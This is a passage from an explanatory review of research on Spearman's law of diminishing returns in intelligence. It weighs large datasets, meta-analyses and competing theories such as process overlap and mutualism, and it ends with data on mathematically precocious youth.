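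Sorjonen and Melin simulated this with 10,000 people and 15 tests. They multiplied all of each person's scores by a single number between 0 and 1, which was lower for greater disturbance. When they split the sample, the law appeared whether most people had a little disturbance or a lot, but not when they removed the disturbance.

Sorjonen and Melin also checked the three modern criteria. When most people scored close to their true ability and a few scored far below it, 81% of 1,000 simulations met all three criteria for the law. With other patterns of disturbance, loadings usually curved and specific variance grew as the law predicts, but g had its longer tail at the high end, so no simulation met all three. They think the first pattern is realistic in many testing situations.

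This doesn't show that disturbances explain the real findings, because nobody has measured how many people they affect or how badly. A lasting weakness in some general mental process would produce the same scores as a disturbance, and in that case the law would be real. Testing people again on another day could help tell the two apart, since a passing illness should be gone by then.

### Uneven scores within a person

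In their follow-up, Sorjonen and colleagues asked whether the modern criteria depend simply on whether people with higher average scores have more even or less even scores. Besides the Brazilian students' test scores, they used reaction times, the results of 415 Olympic decathletes and the incomes of 5,299 Americans in 15 different years. Higher averages went with more even scores among the students, in the reaction times and in the decathlon, but people who earned more on average had incomes that varied more from year to year.

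If able people have more even scores, g tends to have the longer low tail that the law predicts, but specific variance falls as g rises, whereas the law predicts that it grows. Less even scores tend to have the opposite effect on both measures, so the two criteria tend to conflict. Sorjonen and colleagues divided the four datasets into 2,469 overlapping subsamples and found that only 1.3% met both criteria, after weighting by size. They could not check for curved loadings because most of the models that included them failed to produce a stable solution.

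This may be one reason studies with modern methods often give mixed results. Meeting only one of these two criteria is weak evidence for or against the law, because a ceiling or a few extreme scores can push them in opposite directions, and even decathlon results and incomes can meet just one.

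## What a century of human data shows

Most studies have found, as Spearman did, that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among abler people than among less able people, but the difference is usually far smaller than in his data. A few large studies found no support for the law.

### Comparisons of abler and less able groups

The Irish schoolchildren in the example above took part in a study by Deary, Egan and colleagues (1996), *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis*. They were 14 to 17 years old and took the Differential Aptitude Tests, which include abstract reasoning, mechanical reasoning, spelling and clerical speed.

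The first-component shares given earlier are easier to judge when converted to correlations between tests. If every pair of the seven tests correlates equally, the shares in the split by verbal reasoning (43.6% among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers) correspond to correlations of 0.34 and 0.26. The split by spatial ability gives 0.45 and 0.37, and the split by numerical ability gives 0.37 and 0.31. The correlations in Spearman's two groups differed much more (0.78 and 0.47), but one group was a handful of children in special education, whereas Deary and colleagues compared high and low scorers within one school population.

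*Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns. A Meta-Analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. Tests correlated less with one another and had lower g loadings in abler samples. The effect was nearly constant over the century, which is somewhat reassuring because findings due largely to chance tend to shrink as more researchers repeat them. Correlations and loadings rose with age, though Spearman had expected them to fall. Arden and Plomin describe an earlier review of hundreds of studies, by Hartmann and Nyborg, that also supported the law. It found that g did not weaken with age once ability was held constant.

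But a constant effect could still be an artifact, because if all the group comparisons share a bias, adding more of them won't remove it. Sorjonen and colleagues point out that most of the support for the law comes from such comparisons and that newer methods have given less consistent results. A meta-analysis of average correlations and loadings can't include nonlinear factor analysis, so it leaves out the methods that researchers adopted because they distrusted group comparisons.

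A whole population can also become more able over time. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that average test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. The researchers think that people's abilities have become more specialised, but the later sample may simply have come from a different part of the population. People in the two highest education categories made up 34% of the 630 people in the 2005 sample and 58% of the 286 people in the 2018 sample.

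### Pooled results from newer methods

The systematic review *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* covers 51 studies and 264,300 people. It found support for ability differentiation in both children and adults, and the reviewers consider the effects large enough to matter in practice.

The preprint *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* gives the best estimate of the size of the effect. It analyzes the individual scores of 42,207 German children and adolescents in 29 norming samples, the representative groups that test publishers use to set the average score. Publishers collect these samples whether or not the data support the law, so selective publication is less of a worry than usual. The researchers fitted nonlinear factor models to the samples and pooled the results. The pooled coefficient on the squared term (b in the quadratic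 model above) was −0.046, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to −0.028.

To see what this means, take two tests that each have a g loading of 0.7 at average ability and share nothing except g. Suppose that specific variance is the same at every level and that g varies as much within each group as in the whole population. The tests would then correlate as follows:

| Centre of the group on g | b = −0.028 | b = −0.046 | b = −0.064 |
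|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| +1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| +2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

On the central estimate, the correlation in the group at +2 is a little over half that in the group at −2. Correlations in neighbouring groups differ by only 0.06 to 0.08, which helps explain why small studies can easily miss the effect.

The coefficient also fits the Irish results. If eight tests all had a loading of 0.7 and a b of −0.046, and researchers split the sample by scores on one of them, the first component's share of the variance in the other seven would be six or seven percentage points lower in the more able half. The actual gaps were between five and seven points. The old and new methods therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect, although too many easy items could produce both results.

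In the German data, the effect differed between families of tests but rarely between the kinds of ability they measure. This suggests that the way publishers build their tests affects the result, which is a reason for caution. The test families also used different samples of children, which may explain some of the variation.

### Differences between age groups

*The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), by the psychologist Moritz Breit and his colleagues, also covers adults. They analysed data from 4,129 people in the German norming samples for the Wechsler tests, the world's most widely used intelligence tests. Ability differentiation appeared at all ages and was particularly large in young adults.

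Petrova (2026) reports in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* that, among participants aged two to nearly ninety, the diminishing-returns effect was fairly stable through childhood, rose sharply from the middle of adolescence to the late twenties, and then became more moderate. Separately from ability, the general factor weakened between early childhood and the first years of school, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty.

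A sample of 4,129 is small for such a detailed curve. Only some of these people were young adults, and the comparison is between people of different ages, not the same people over time. The tests also left out some abilities, such as processing sounds.

Two studies of adolescents give partial support for the rise. Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, analysed the scores of 7,127 American students aged 12 to 17 on a computerised version of the US military's aptitude battery. They found ability differentiation, which was stronger among older students. The test was adaptive, giving harder questions to students who did well, so ceiling effects are a less likely explanation than with a fixed test.

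The second sample had 1,506 German students aged 10 to 18, who took a different battery, the Berlin Intelligence Structure Test. There was little evidence of ability differentiation overall, though again there was more among older students. This is not strong evidence against the law, because by the power estimate given earlier, a study of this size would miss the effect almost one time in five.

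The much larger pooled German data do not confirm that the effect grows during childhood and adolescence. Some of the 29 samples showed such a trend, but the pooled estimate was only −0.005, with a confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.002. The samples contained no adults, so we can't use them to test whether the effect peaks in the twenties.

### Seventeen thousand American schoolchildren

The study by Bardach and colleagues covered 17,979 American children who entered kindergarten in 2010. Trained staff tested them individually up to seven times, in mathematics, reading, science, repeating digits backwards, and sorting cards by rules that change. The mathematics and reading tests began with 18 questions that determined whether a child went on to an easy, medium or hard set, which made able children less likely to reach the top score. Scores in the three school subjects also accounted for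 each question's difficulty.

The researchers fitted a bifactor model to all 34 sets of scores at once (science started one round later than the other tests). In this model, each child has one level of g and one level of specific ability for each of the five tests, all fixed for the whole period, but the effects of g and specific ability on scores can change from year to year. The model fitted much better when the researchers allowed the effect of g to curve and to interact with specific ability.

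The 26 reliably negative quadratic terms ranged from −0.04 to −0.16. The average of all 34 terms was about −0.07, so the effect was somewhat larger than in the pooled German data but still modest. The table compares each test's first round with fifth grade.

| Test | g loading | Quadratic term | Loading on specific ability | Interaction of g and specific ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.02 → −0.12 | −0.03 → 0.38 | 0.16 → −0.11 |
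| Reading | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.00 | −0.01 → 0.37 | −0.08 → −0.05 |
| Science | 0.71 → 0.78 | −0.01 → −0.09 | 0.38 → 0.40 | −0.13 → −0.16 |
| Card sorting | 0.44 → 0.47 | −0.08 → −0.14 | 0.08 → 0.45 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| Digits backwards | 0.72 → 0.60 | 0.11 → −0.08 | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

The law held most clearly for card sorting, where all seven quadratic terms were negative. Staff switched to a harder computerised version in second grade because most children would have found the original too easy. The quadratic term was −0.13 just before the switch and −0.15 just after it, so an overly easy test can't fully explain the effect. For reading, the effect had disappeared by third grade and did not return.

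Specific abilities became much more important as the children grew older. Specific ability accounted for less than 1% of the variance in repeating digits backwards at the start of kindergarten and 29% in fourth grade, while the share due to g fell from 51% to 35%. Science was an exception, because its specific loading was already 0.38 in the first round and never rose above 0.44. All five specific loadings dipped slightly in fifth grade, but none of the dips was statistically significant.

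Investment theory can explain the growth in mathematics and reading, since children put different amounts of effort into school subjects. It is a less natural explanation for the growth in repeating digits backwards, which few children practise. Bardach and colleagues suggest that changes in strategy may also contribute. They had only one test for each ability, so they can't separate, for example, a talent for mathematics from skill at this particular mathematics test. The growth is also a change with age, so it doesn't show that specific abilities matter more among more able children of the same age.

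The interactions between g and specific ability do address that question. If specific talents mattered more to children with high g, the interactions would be positive. But 23 of the 34 were negative, six were positive, and five did not differ reliably from zero. They were negative every year for reading, science and card sorting. For repeating digits backwards, they were slightly positive in three years and close to zero in the others.

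In mathematics, children with high g gained more from specific mathematical ability than children with low g in first grade, but less by fifth grade. In first grade, one standard deviation of specific ability corresponded to a gain of about 0.42 standardised points for a child at g = +2 and almost none for a child at g = −2. By fifth grade, the gain was about 0.16 points at g = +2 and 0.60 at g = −2.

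These results support the version of the law in which g loadings fall, but mostly contradict the version in which specific variance grows. A negative interaction means that stable specific talents produce smaller differences among children with high g, which would make an able child's scores more even. The model cannot show whether the remaining variance, which includes measurement error and year-to-year changes, also depends on g.

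Because new lessons build on old ones, a child's mathematics score may resemble last year's even without the influence of g. Bardach and colleagues therefore tested a model in which each score depends directly on the previous one, and their conclusions about g and its interactions held. Both g loadings and specific loadings became smaller, but the quadratic terms and interactions kept largely the same pattern. However, they did not register their analysis in advance, and the choice of a bifactor model affects what counts as a specific ability.

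Studies that predict school performance are also relevant. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* used norming samples for two editions of the Woodcock–Johnson, an American test battery, with 4,470 and 3,891 schoolchildren. General ability (g) had a stronger effect on reading in the low-ability group than in the others. After the researchers removed g from broad abilities such as working memory, the effects of those abilities were similar in all groups. Broad abilities therefore mattered relatively more among able children, mainly because g mattered less.

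The same paper reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, narrow scores from a medical school admission test predicted grades better among people with lower g. In a German study, broad abilities added more to the prediction of school grades among students with high IQs.

### Null and contrary results

Arden and Plomin gave their paper on British twins the title *Scant evidence*, but whenever they analysed boys and girls together, the less able group had the larger first-component share, as Spearman expected. They put one twin from each pair in sample A and the other in sample B, and compared less able and more able children within each sample. The shares for both sexes together were:

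| Age | Sample A, less able | Sample A, more able | Sample B, less able | Sample B, more able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.9% | 42.3% | 45.7% | 41.0% |
| 9 | 53.3% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

The average gap is three points. With three tests, that corresponds to a difference in correlation of about 0.045, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 among the Irish children. Only the gaps at age 7 were statistically significant, but this mainly reflects the number of children tested rather than their abilities. In sample A the gap was slightly larger at age 10 than at age 7, but there were only about 820 children at age 10 and more than 4,700 at age 7. The results at age 9 are harder to explain by sample size, because each sample had about 3,100 children and the gap in sample B was only 0.4 points. Among the girls in sample B, the more able group had a slightly larger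 share than the less able group.

The six comparisons are not independent, because both samples consist of twins and the same families appear at different ages. The researchers left out children who scored more than three standard deviations from the average on a test, so the study doesn't cover the most extreme scores. The results still support a small effect more than they support no effect.

Arden and Plomin also cite a study by Facon (2004) that found no convincing evidence for the law in a French norming sample of 574 children aged 4 to 9. A sample of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the German data. Some tests are also still very hard for children at that age, which may reverse the pattern, as it may have among the American children at the start of kindergarten.

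Hartmann and Teasdale (2004) tested the law in two samples of Danish military draftees, each with more than 25,000 people, and Arden and Plomin list the study among those that went against it. Small sample size can't explain this result. Draftees are mostly young adults, the group in which the German Wechsler data showed the largest effect. Differences between the tests might explain the contradiction, but nobody has shown that they do.

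The Wechsler tests have given conflicting results. A 2008 analysis of large norming samples found no evidence that g weakens as ability or age increases. It covered the children's test in the United States, Canada and Australia, and the adult test in those countries and the Netherlands. In the German samples and the Hungarian adults described earlier, g did weaken at higher ability. The law may therefore depend on the edition of a test, the country or the method of analysis, which would make it harder to treat as a general fact about human minds.

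In *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age*, Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018) used local structural equation models to test whether the link between fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge) changes with age or years of education. In a norming sample for the Woodcock–Johnson, they found no effect of age, education or the two combined.

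This is only indirect evidence against the law, because years of education are a rough measure of ability. Many able people leave school early, and people born in different decades had different opportunities to study. Researchers who use education in place of g could miss a modest change with g. The study is more informative about age, which the researchers could measure exactly.

### How large and how secure the effect is

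The law probably holds for many test batteries, but the general factor tends to weaken gradually as ability rises, and it is still present among able people. In the pooled German estimate, a test's g loading falls by about 0.09 for each standard deviation of g. A loading of 0.70 at average ability would fall to about 0.61 at one standard deviation above average and 0.52 at two.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Split samples, nonlinear factor analysis, adaptive tests and an analysis of individual items all support the direction, and these methods don't all have the same weaknesses. The size varies between test families and between subjects, and the Danish and international Wechsler results remain unexplained. The evidence that g loadings fall is also much better than the evidence that able people have larger specific strengths and weaknesses. The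 American data mostly suggest the opposite of the second claim.

Evidence about exceptionally able people is very thin. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above average, and only about one in 740 is more than three above. The following numbers are what one would expect in representative samples of the same size:

| Sample | Total | Above +2 | Above +3 |
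|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled German children and adolescents | 42,207 | 960 | 57 |
| American schoolchildren | 17,979 | 409 | 24 |
| German Wechsler samples | 4,129 | 94 | 6 |

The 57 people above +3 in the pooled German data would be spread over 29 samples, about two in each. The six in the Wechsler samples could be any age from early childhood to old age.

Studies that divide people into groups often set the bar for high ability much lower. In the study of reading, the high group was the top quarter, which starts at an IQ of about 110. The researchers chose this cutoff partly because a higher one would have made the group too small. Finding 1,450 people more than two standard deviations above the mean would require testing about 64,000 randomly chosen people. Recruiting them from selective schools or universities would be easier but would bring back range restriction. Few ordinary tests also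 have enough hard questions to measure differences among such people well.

A quadratic curve still gives a prediction for these people, but people closer to the average largely determine its shape. The existing human data can't show whether g loadings keep falling at the top, level off, or even rise on tests that are hard enough.

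## Why abilities might come apart at high general ability

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why the general factor, g, weakens as ability rises, and what to expect of exceptionally able people depends largely on which is right. In some, g is a real resource that loses its value once a person has enough of it. In others, g is only a by-product of processes that many tests share or of skills that help one another grow.

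### Mental energy

Spearman described specific abilities as engines powered by mental energy, and held that extra energy does less for an engine that already has plenty. He thought these abilities were very narrow, and he found no evidence for broad faculties such as memory or observation.

However, the returns on a better engine could diminish too. If scores rise ever more slowly with both energy and engine quality, the score differences due to each shrink together at the top and the correlations stay the same. The law follows only if extra energy loses its value faster than a better engine does, and the analogy gives no reason to expect this. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) follow Detterman in rejecting diminishing returns as an explanation. They add that no candidate for the energy, such as mental speed, working memory or brain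 size, is generally accepted as the single cause of g.

A later variant treats g as fuel. Ziegler and Peikert (2018), in *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve*, argue that specific abilities can affect performance only once a person has enough g to run them. Suppose an engine's output is its fuel (g) multiplied by its efficiency (a specific ability). An engine with an efficiency of 3 produces 10 more units than one with an efficiency of 2 when each has 10 units of fuel, and 50 more when each has 50.

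On this account, a specific talent should help people with high g more, but among the American schoolchildren described earlier it mostly helped them less. Ziegler and Peikert did find that specific abilities predicted school grades slightly better than g when their analysis allowed for curved relationships. Their data could not show whether this account explains the result. Motivation and learning style might also matter more once a student is able enough to understand the material.

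### A damaged central process

Detterman and Daniel proposed that in people of low ability, a central process that every task needs works badly, which holds all their skills down to about the same level. A person's skills can differ when that process works well.

In a simple version, each test score is the lower of two capacities, one central and one specific to that test. A person with specific capacities of 40, 60 and 90 scores 30 on all three tests if their central capacity is 30. If it is 70, the scores are 40, 60 and 70, and if it is 90 or more, they are 40, 60 and 90. Once central capacity exceeds every specific capacity, raising it further doesn't change the scores, so the law should have an end point.

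Fogarty and Stankov suspect that the law depends on the very high correlations found in groups of extremely low ability, which would fit this account. But the Irish children came from an ordinary school population, and the general factor was still weaker in the abler half. Either a central process limits many people who have no obvious impairment, or something else contributes. Van der Maas and colleagues also complain that the account hasn't been developed in enough detail to predict how the general factor should change with age.

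### Process overlap theory

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more precise bottleneck in 2016. Their process overlap theory builds on an idea from Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Thomson did not identify the elements. Kovacs and Conway divide them into two kinds:

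- Executive processes control attention. They include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing a habitual response. Many kinds of test need them.
- Specific processes handle one kind of material, such as words or shapes, so only some tests need them.

No single process takes part in every task, so the theory has no general ability in it. In the version set out in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a strong process can make up for a weak one of the same kind but not for one of the other kind. A large vocabulary is no help to someone who has lost track of the question. In its simplest form this gives

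chance of solving an item = G × S

where G is the chance that the executive processes cope with the item and S is the chance that the specific processes do. Each chance rises along an S-shaped curve as the person's ability exceeds the item's difficulty, and an item has a separate difficulty for each kind of process.

Now compare two people with different executive processes, and improve the specific process of each from 50% to 90%:

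| Executive process succeeds | Item solved, specific process at 50% | Item solved, specific process at 90% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 95% of the time | 47.5% | 85.5% | 38 points |

The same improvement adds almost five times as many points to the score of the person with good executive processes. The other person still fails most items because the executive process has usually already failed.

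In both rows, though, the improvement multiplies the success rate by 1.8, so the gap in points alone doesn't establish the law. What matters is how much each kind of process contributes to differences between people. A small rise in executive ability raises the chance of success in proportion to G(1 − G)S, and the same rise in specific ability raises it in proportion to GS(1 − S). Dividing one by the other gives

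effect of executive ability / effect of specific ability = (1 − G)/(1 − S)

So each kind of process matters in proportion to how often it fails. Suppose that specific processes succeed 70% of the time and that people differ equally in executive and specific ability. In a group whose executive processes succeed 20% of the time, the ratio of executive to specific failure rates is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Comparing variances means squaring that ratio, which gives executive ability about 88% of the systematic differences in success. In a group whose executive processes succeed 95% of the time, its share is only about 3%. Different kinds of test share executive processes, so the tests correlate strongly in the first group and weakly in the second.

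The result depends on difficulty as much as on ability. Suppose the task is much easier, so that the weaker specific process succeeds 98% of the time, the stronger one 99.8% and the good executive process 99.9%. The overall success rates are then 97.9% and 99.7%, and the 38-point gap shrinks to less than two points, so the test provides almost no information about specific talents. If a task is instead so hard that even good executive processes fail 80% of the time, an able person's results match the top row of the table.

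The kind of difficulty also matters. Rarer words make a vocabulary test harder for verbal processes, while a distracting second task makes it harder for executive ones. Only the second change should strengthen the correlations among able people. This fits Fogarty and Stankov's finding that scores on a battery that included double tasks were more closely related among boys of high ability than among boys of low ability. Doing two tasks at once also changed how strongly scores correlated with a general aptitude test. The correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.73 for finding hidden figures, but fell from 0.65 to 0.47 for the harder task of spotting changed letters, perhaps because the combination overwhelmed many of the boys. These correlations come from only 45 boys and are inflated because the researchers picked boys from the two ends of the ability range.

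### Testing the bottleneck

The theory's proponents have shown that a general factor can arise without a general ability. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, they simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each, 50 of them executive. Verbal and spatial test items each used about six executive and 14 specific processes, while reasoning items each used about 14 executive and six specific ones. A model with g at the top fitted the scores well. Three kinds of executive process each accounted for about 16% of the variance in g, even though they were unrelated to one another. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't show that human minds work this way.

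Kovacs, Molenaar and Conway (2019), in *The domain specificity of working memory is a matter of ability*, tested the theory on real people. They reasoned that the law should also hold within working memory, which keeps information available while a person does something else. They analyzed 5,316 people's scores on three tasks, one of which involved remembering letters while checking equations. The tasks' loadings on a general working-memory factor fell as working memory improved, by about 14% per standard deviation for the spatial task, 7% for the task with equations and 2% for the one with reading. In their model, they let leftover variance change with ability to absorb the effect of too many easy items.

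A second study, of 249 people, tested a more distinctive prediction. If executive processes are the bottleneck, working-memory tasks should correlate less strongly in people with better fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), because fluid reasoning draws heavily on those processes. Verbal and spatial ability should affect the correlations less. Correlations between simple short-term memory tasks, where people only store and repeat a list, should change little.

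The results followed this pattern. Fluid reasoning had a reliable weakening effect in working memory (estimate −0.198, standard error 0.089), while verbal and spatial ability did not. In short-term memory, none of the three abilities had a reliable effect. But the estimate for fluid reasoning there (0.065, standard error 0.135) is too imprecise to differ reliably from the one for working memory. The study therefore provides better support for an effect of fluid reasoning than for a difference between the two kinds of memory.

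The most serious difficulty for process-overlap theory is finding the executive processes it proposes. Its proponents admit they originally treated these processes as a black box. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in 237 young adults who took four reasoning tests and twelve executive tasks. Each executive task had an easier and a harder condition. In one task, people named the colour of a word's ink, which takes longer when the word names a different colour. The researchers separated the extra time each person needed in the harder condition from that person's general speed.

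General speed correlated with fluid intelligence at between 0.17 and 0.36, with faster people scoring higher. The factors specific to executive processes correlated with it at 0.22 at most, so none explained more than about 5% of the variance. The proponents also found less support than they had expected when they reanalysed three datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people. Only one of three executive measures contributed independently to g, whereas all three did in their simulation.

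The theory's defenders blame the measures, because psychologists designed many attention tasks to produce the same effect in everyone, not to rank people. Frischkorn and von Bastian's method answers part of this complaint by removing random measurement error, but it adds processes together where the theory multiplies them. Their participants were also mostly well educated. If executive processes matter least among able people, their effect would be hard to detect in such a sample. That defence is reasonable, but would be more convincing if the same tasks predicted reasoning well in a less able group.

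Vocabulary is another problem for the theory, because recalling a word's meaning seems to need little control of attention, yet vocabulary tests are among the most g-loaded. The theory also doesn't allow a specific skill to compensate for weak executive processes. If g reflects those processes, specific ability should always be worth more at high g, as in the worked example, but in most of the American results it was worth less. The statistical "specific ability" in that study may not match what Kovacs and Conway mean by a specific process, but the conflict is direct enough to need explaining.

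### Investment theory

Raymond Cattell, the psychologist who distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence, proposed an investment theory that could explain the vocabulary result. It holds that people gain knowledge by applying fluid reasoning to learning. A vocabulary test itself takes little reasoning, but the score reflects years of working out what words mean.

According to *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span*, the theory explains the law if people with more ability have more choice about where to invest it. A student who struggles with every lesson has little time for anything else, while one who finishes early can take up chess or Latin. Two equally able students who finish early may therefore end up with very different knowledge.

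This explanation predicts that the gaps between a person's abilities widen over years of specialisation. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* proposes testing this by following people who keep investing in one area, to see whether mathematical ability increasingly exceeds verbal ability in those who choose science, and the reverse in those who choose the humanities. The study would also need to compare people at different levels of g, because specialisation could widen the gaps equally at every level.

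Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues write in *More than "just 1 g"?* (2026) that there is limited direct support for investment, the idea that people invest fluid ability in crystallised abilities. They cite Ferrer and McArdle (2004), who published perhaps the most thorough test and concluded that people do not appear to do this. Defenders reply that education and other influences also shape what people know. That is surely true, but each influence they add makes the theory harder to refute.

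Investment also might not produce the pattern the law describes, because able students can spread their spare time over every subject, and schools often reward them for doing so. In the life-span research, which covers eight studies of people aged 4 to 85, new abilities depended closely on g while they were forming and varied more freely once established. This suggests that the stage of learning matters as well as the level of ability.

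### Mutualism

Mutualism has no central resource at all. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species in a lake can help one another flourish. Each mental skill grows towards a limit set by its own resources, and other skills raise that limit. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn a good strategy, which in turn makes better use of memory. When growth stops, their equations give

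final level of a skill = its own resources + help from all the other skills

The main simulation had 16 skills with average resources of 3, and each skill was raised by 5% of the level of every other skill. The average final level x therefore satisfies x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12. The resources for different skills were independent, but the final skill levels correlated at about 0.5 because anyone with above-average resources for a few skills gains a little in all 16.

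This explains the positive manifold without g, but it does not produce Spearman's law in adults. Each fully developed skill is a weighted sum of all the resources, with the same weights for everyone, so if the resources follow a bell curve, the general factor is equally strong at every level of ability.

In the main simulation, the general factor strengthened and then weakened during growth, and it peaked later in the less able group. Abler people could therefore have a stronger or weaker general factor than less able people, depending on when researchers test them. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the help from 5% to 6.5%, the general factor formed early and then stayed stable. That small change also raises the average final level from 12 to 120, so the model is very sensitive to a quantity that nobody has measured.

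The model can produce more separate abilities if the links between skills grow more uneven over time, with some skills helping each other more and others starting to compete. Becoming a chess expert, for instance, leaves less time for other specialities. But this change adds something like investment to the model by hand, and the researchers did not pursue it further because the evidence on how abilities separate with age was so inconsistent.

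### Once the bottleneck is gone

Under process overlap theory, a person whose executive processes succeed 20% of the time and whose specific processes succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time on three tests would score 10%, 14% and 18%. If the executive processes always succeeded, the scores would rise to 50%, 70% and 90%. The specific processes would be no better than before, but the existing differences between them would become visible, as long as the tests were hard enough to show them.

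The other theories predict different things for such a person:

| Theory | Soon after the change | After years of learning | Could the theory be true if the law were false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental energy | Further energy adds little to any score | No clear prediction | Yes, if extra energy kept its value |
| Damaged central process | Existing strengths and weaknesses appear | No clear prediction | Only if damage were too rare or mild to affect the data |
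| Process overlap | Existing strengths and weaknesses appear on hard enough tests | No clear prediction | Only if tests kept straining executive processes at every level |
| Investment | Little change in knowledge | Gaps widen if the person specialises | Yes, if able people spread their learning evenly |
| Mutualism | No general bottleneck to remove | A gain in one skill spreads to the rest | Yes, the basic adult model implies no law |

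In the mutualism simulation, giving one skill an extra unit of resources eventually raises that skill by 1.14 units and each of the others by 0.19.

Studies so far have tested these predictions indirectly, by comparing different people. A more direct experiment would strengthen some people's executive processes and then check whether their scores spread apart. It would also distinguish the bottleneck accounts, which predict a change on the next test, from investment theory, which predicts a change only after further learning.

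Spearman's law failed in two very large samples of Danish draftees, which is hard to explain under Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory but not under mutualism. Process overlap theory could accommodate the result if the Danish tests taxed the executive processes of able and less able men alike. But that explanation could be used for any null result unless researchers measured a test's executive demands before looking at the correlations.

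## Specific talents, uneven profiles and savants

If general ability constrains people less as it rises, the most able people should have the most uneven talents. Some gifted children and savants (people with one skill far above their general level) do have very uneven profiles. But researchers select both groups for high scores or striking skills, and that selection can itself produce much of the unevenness.

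### Level and tilt

Ability tilt is a person's score in one domain minus their score in another. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of two people who take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal ability, and the other scores 500 and 300. Both have a mathematical tilt of 200 points, although their general levels are far apart. Two people can also have the same total but opposite tilts, for instance if one scores 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal ability and the other scores 500 and 700.

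Tilt carries information that the total lacks. If M and V are two test scores with equal variance, then

covariance of (M + V) and (M − V) = variance of M − variance of V = 0

so knowing someone's total does not improve a straight-line prediction of their tilt. In the basic factor model, tilt is

M − V = (λM − λV) × g + (remainder of M − remainder of V)

If the two tests have equal g loadings, g cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving only the specific parts. Growing specific variance would widen this difference, but an equal fall in loadings would not. Part of any tilt is also measurement error. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.7, a third of the variance in the difference between them is error.

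### Very able adolescents

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers invited children who scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests to take the SAT about five years early. Testing them early matters because, at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum on both the math and verbal halves and looked equally good at both.

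*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 participants who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal ability before age 13. About one child in 10,000 reaches each of these scores at that age. The researchers called a profile tilted if the two scores differed by more than one standard deviation, and flat otherwise.

| Group | People | Mathematics | Verbal | Mathematics, in standard deviations | Verbal, in standard deviations |
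|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-math | 185 | 729 | 473 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| High-verbal | 73 | 556 | 660 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Flat | 62 | 719 | 632 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The last two columns show how far each group scored above the average child in the talent search. Children in the search were already in about the top 3% for their age, and they averaged 430 in mathematics and 370 in verbal ability. Four in five of the 320 had tilted profiles, and in both tilted groups the average gap between the two subjects was more than two standard deviations. Even in their weaker subject, both groups scored well above the average for the search.

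The sampling rule can explain most of these gaps, so they aren't strong evidence that talents are less correlated at the top. Mathematics and verbal scores correlated at about 0.55 among all the children in the search. Children who are 3.5 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics should therefore average only about 0.55 × 3.5, or 1.9, above it in verbal ability. The high-math and flat groups together, most of whom must have qualified on mathematics, averaged 3.5 above the mean in mathematics and 1.9 above it in verbal ability. This matches the prediction almost exactly and gives no sign that the correlation weakens at the top. The check is rough, because the best mathematicians may have reached the maximum score of 800 and a few children with flat profiles qualified on verbal ability alone.

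The same rule makes the flat group look the most able. A child needed only one very high score to qualify, so a second very high score raised the total and flattened the profile. The average total was 1,351 in the flat group, 1,202 in the high-math group and 1,216 in the high-verbal group. These averages can't show whether unevenness rises or falls with general ability in a sample chosen differently.

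Lubinski and colleagues estimate from the totals that the participants had an average IQ of 186. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because on a bell curve with their standard deviation of 16, only about one person in 26 million scores that high, far too few to supply 320 children in four years.

### Tilt and later work

When the participants were 23, the researchers asked about their degrees, including those they still intended to get, and their accomplishments.

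| Outcome | High-math | Flat | High-verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree in mathematics, physical science, engineering or computing | 69% | 58% | 29% |
| Bachelor's degree in humanities or arts | 8% | 23% | 42% |
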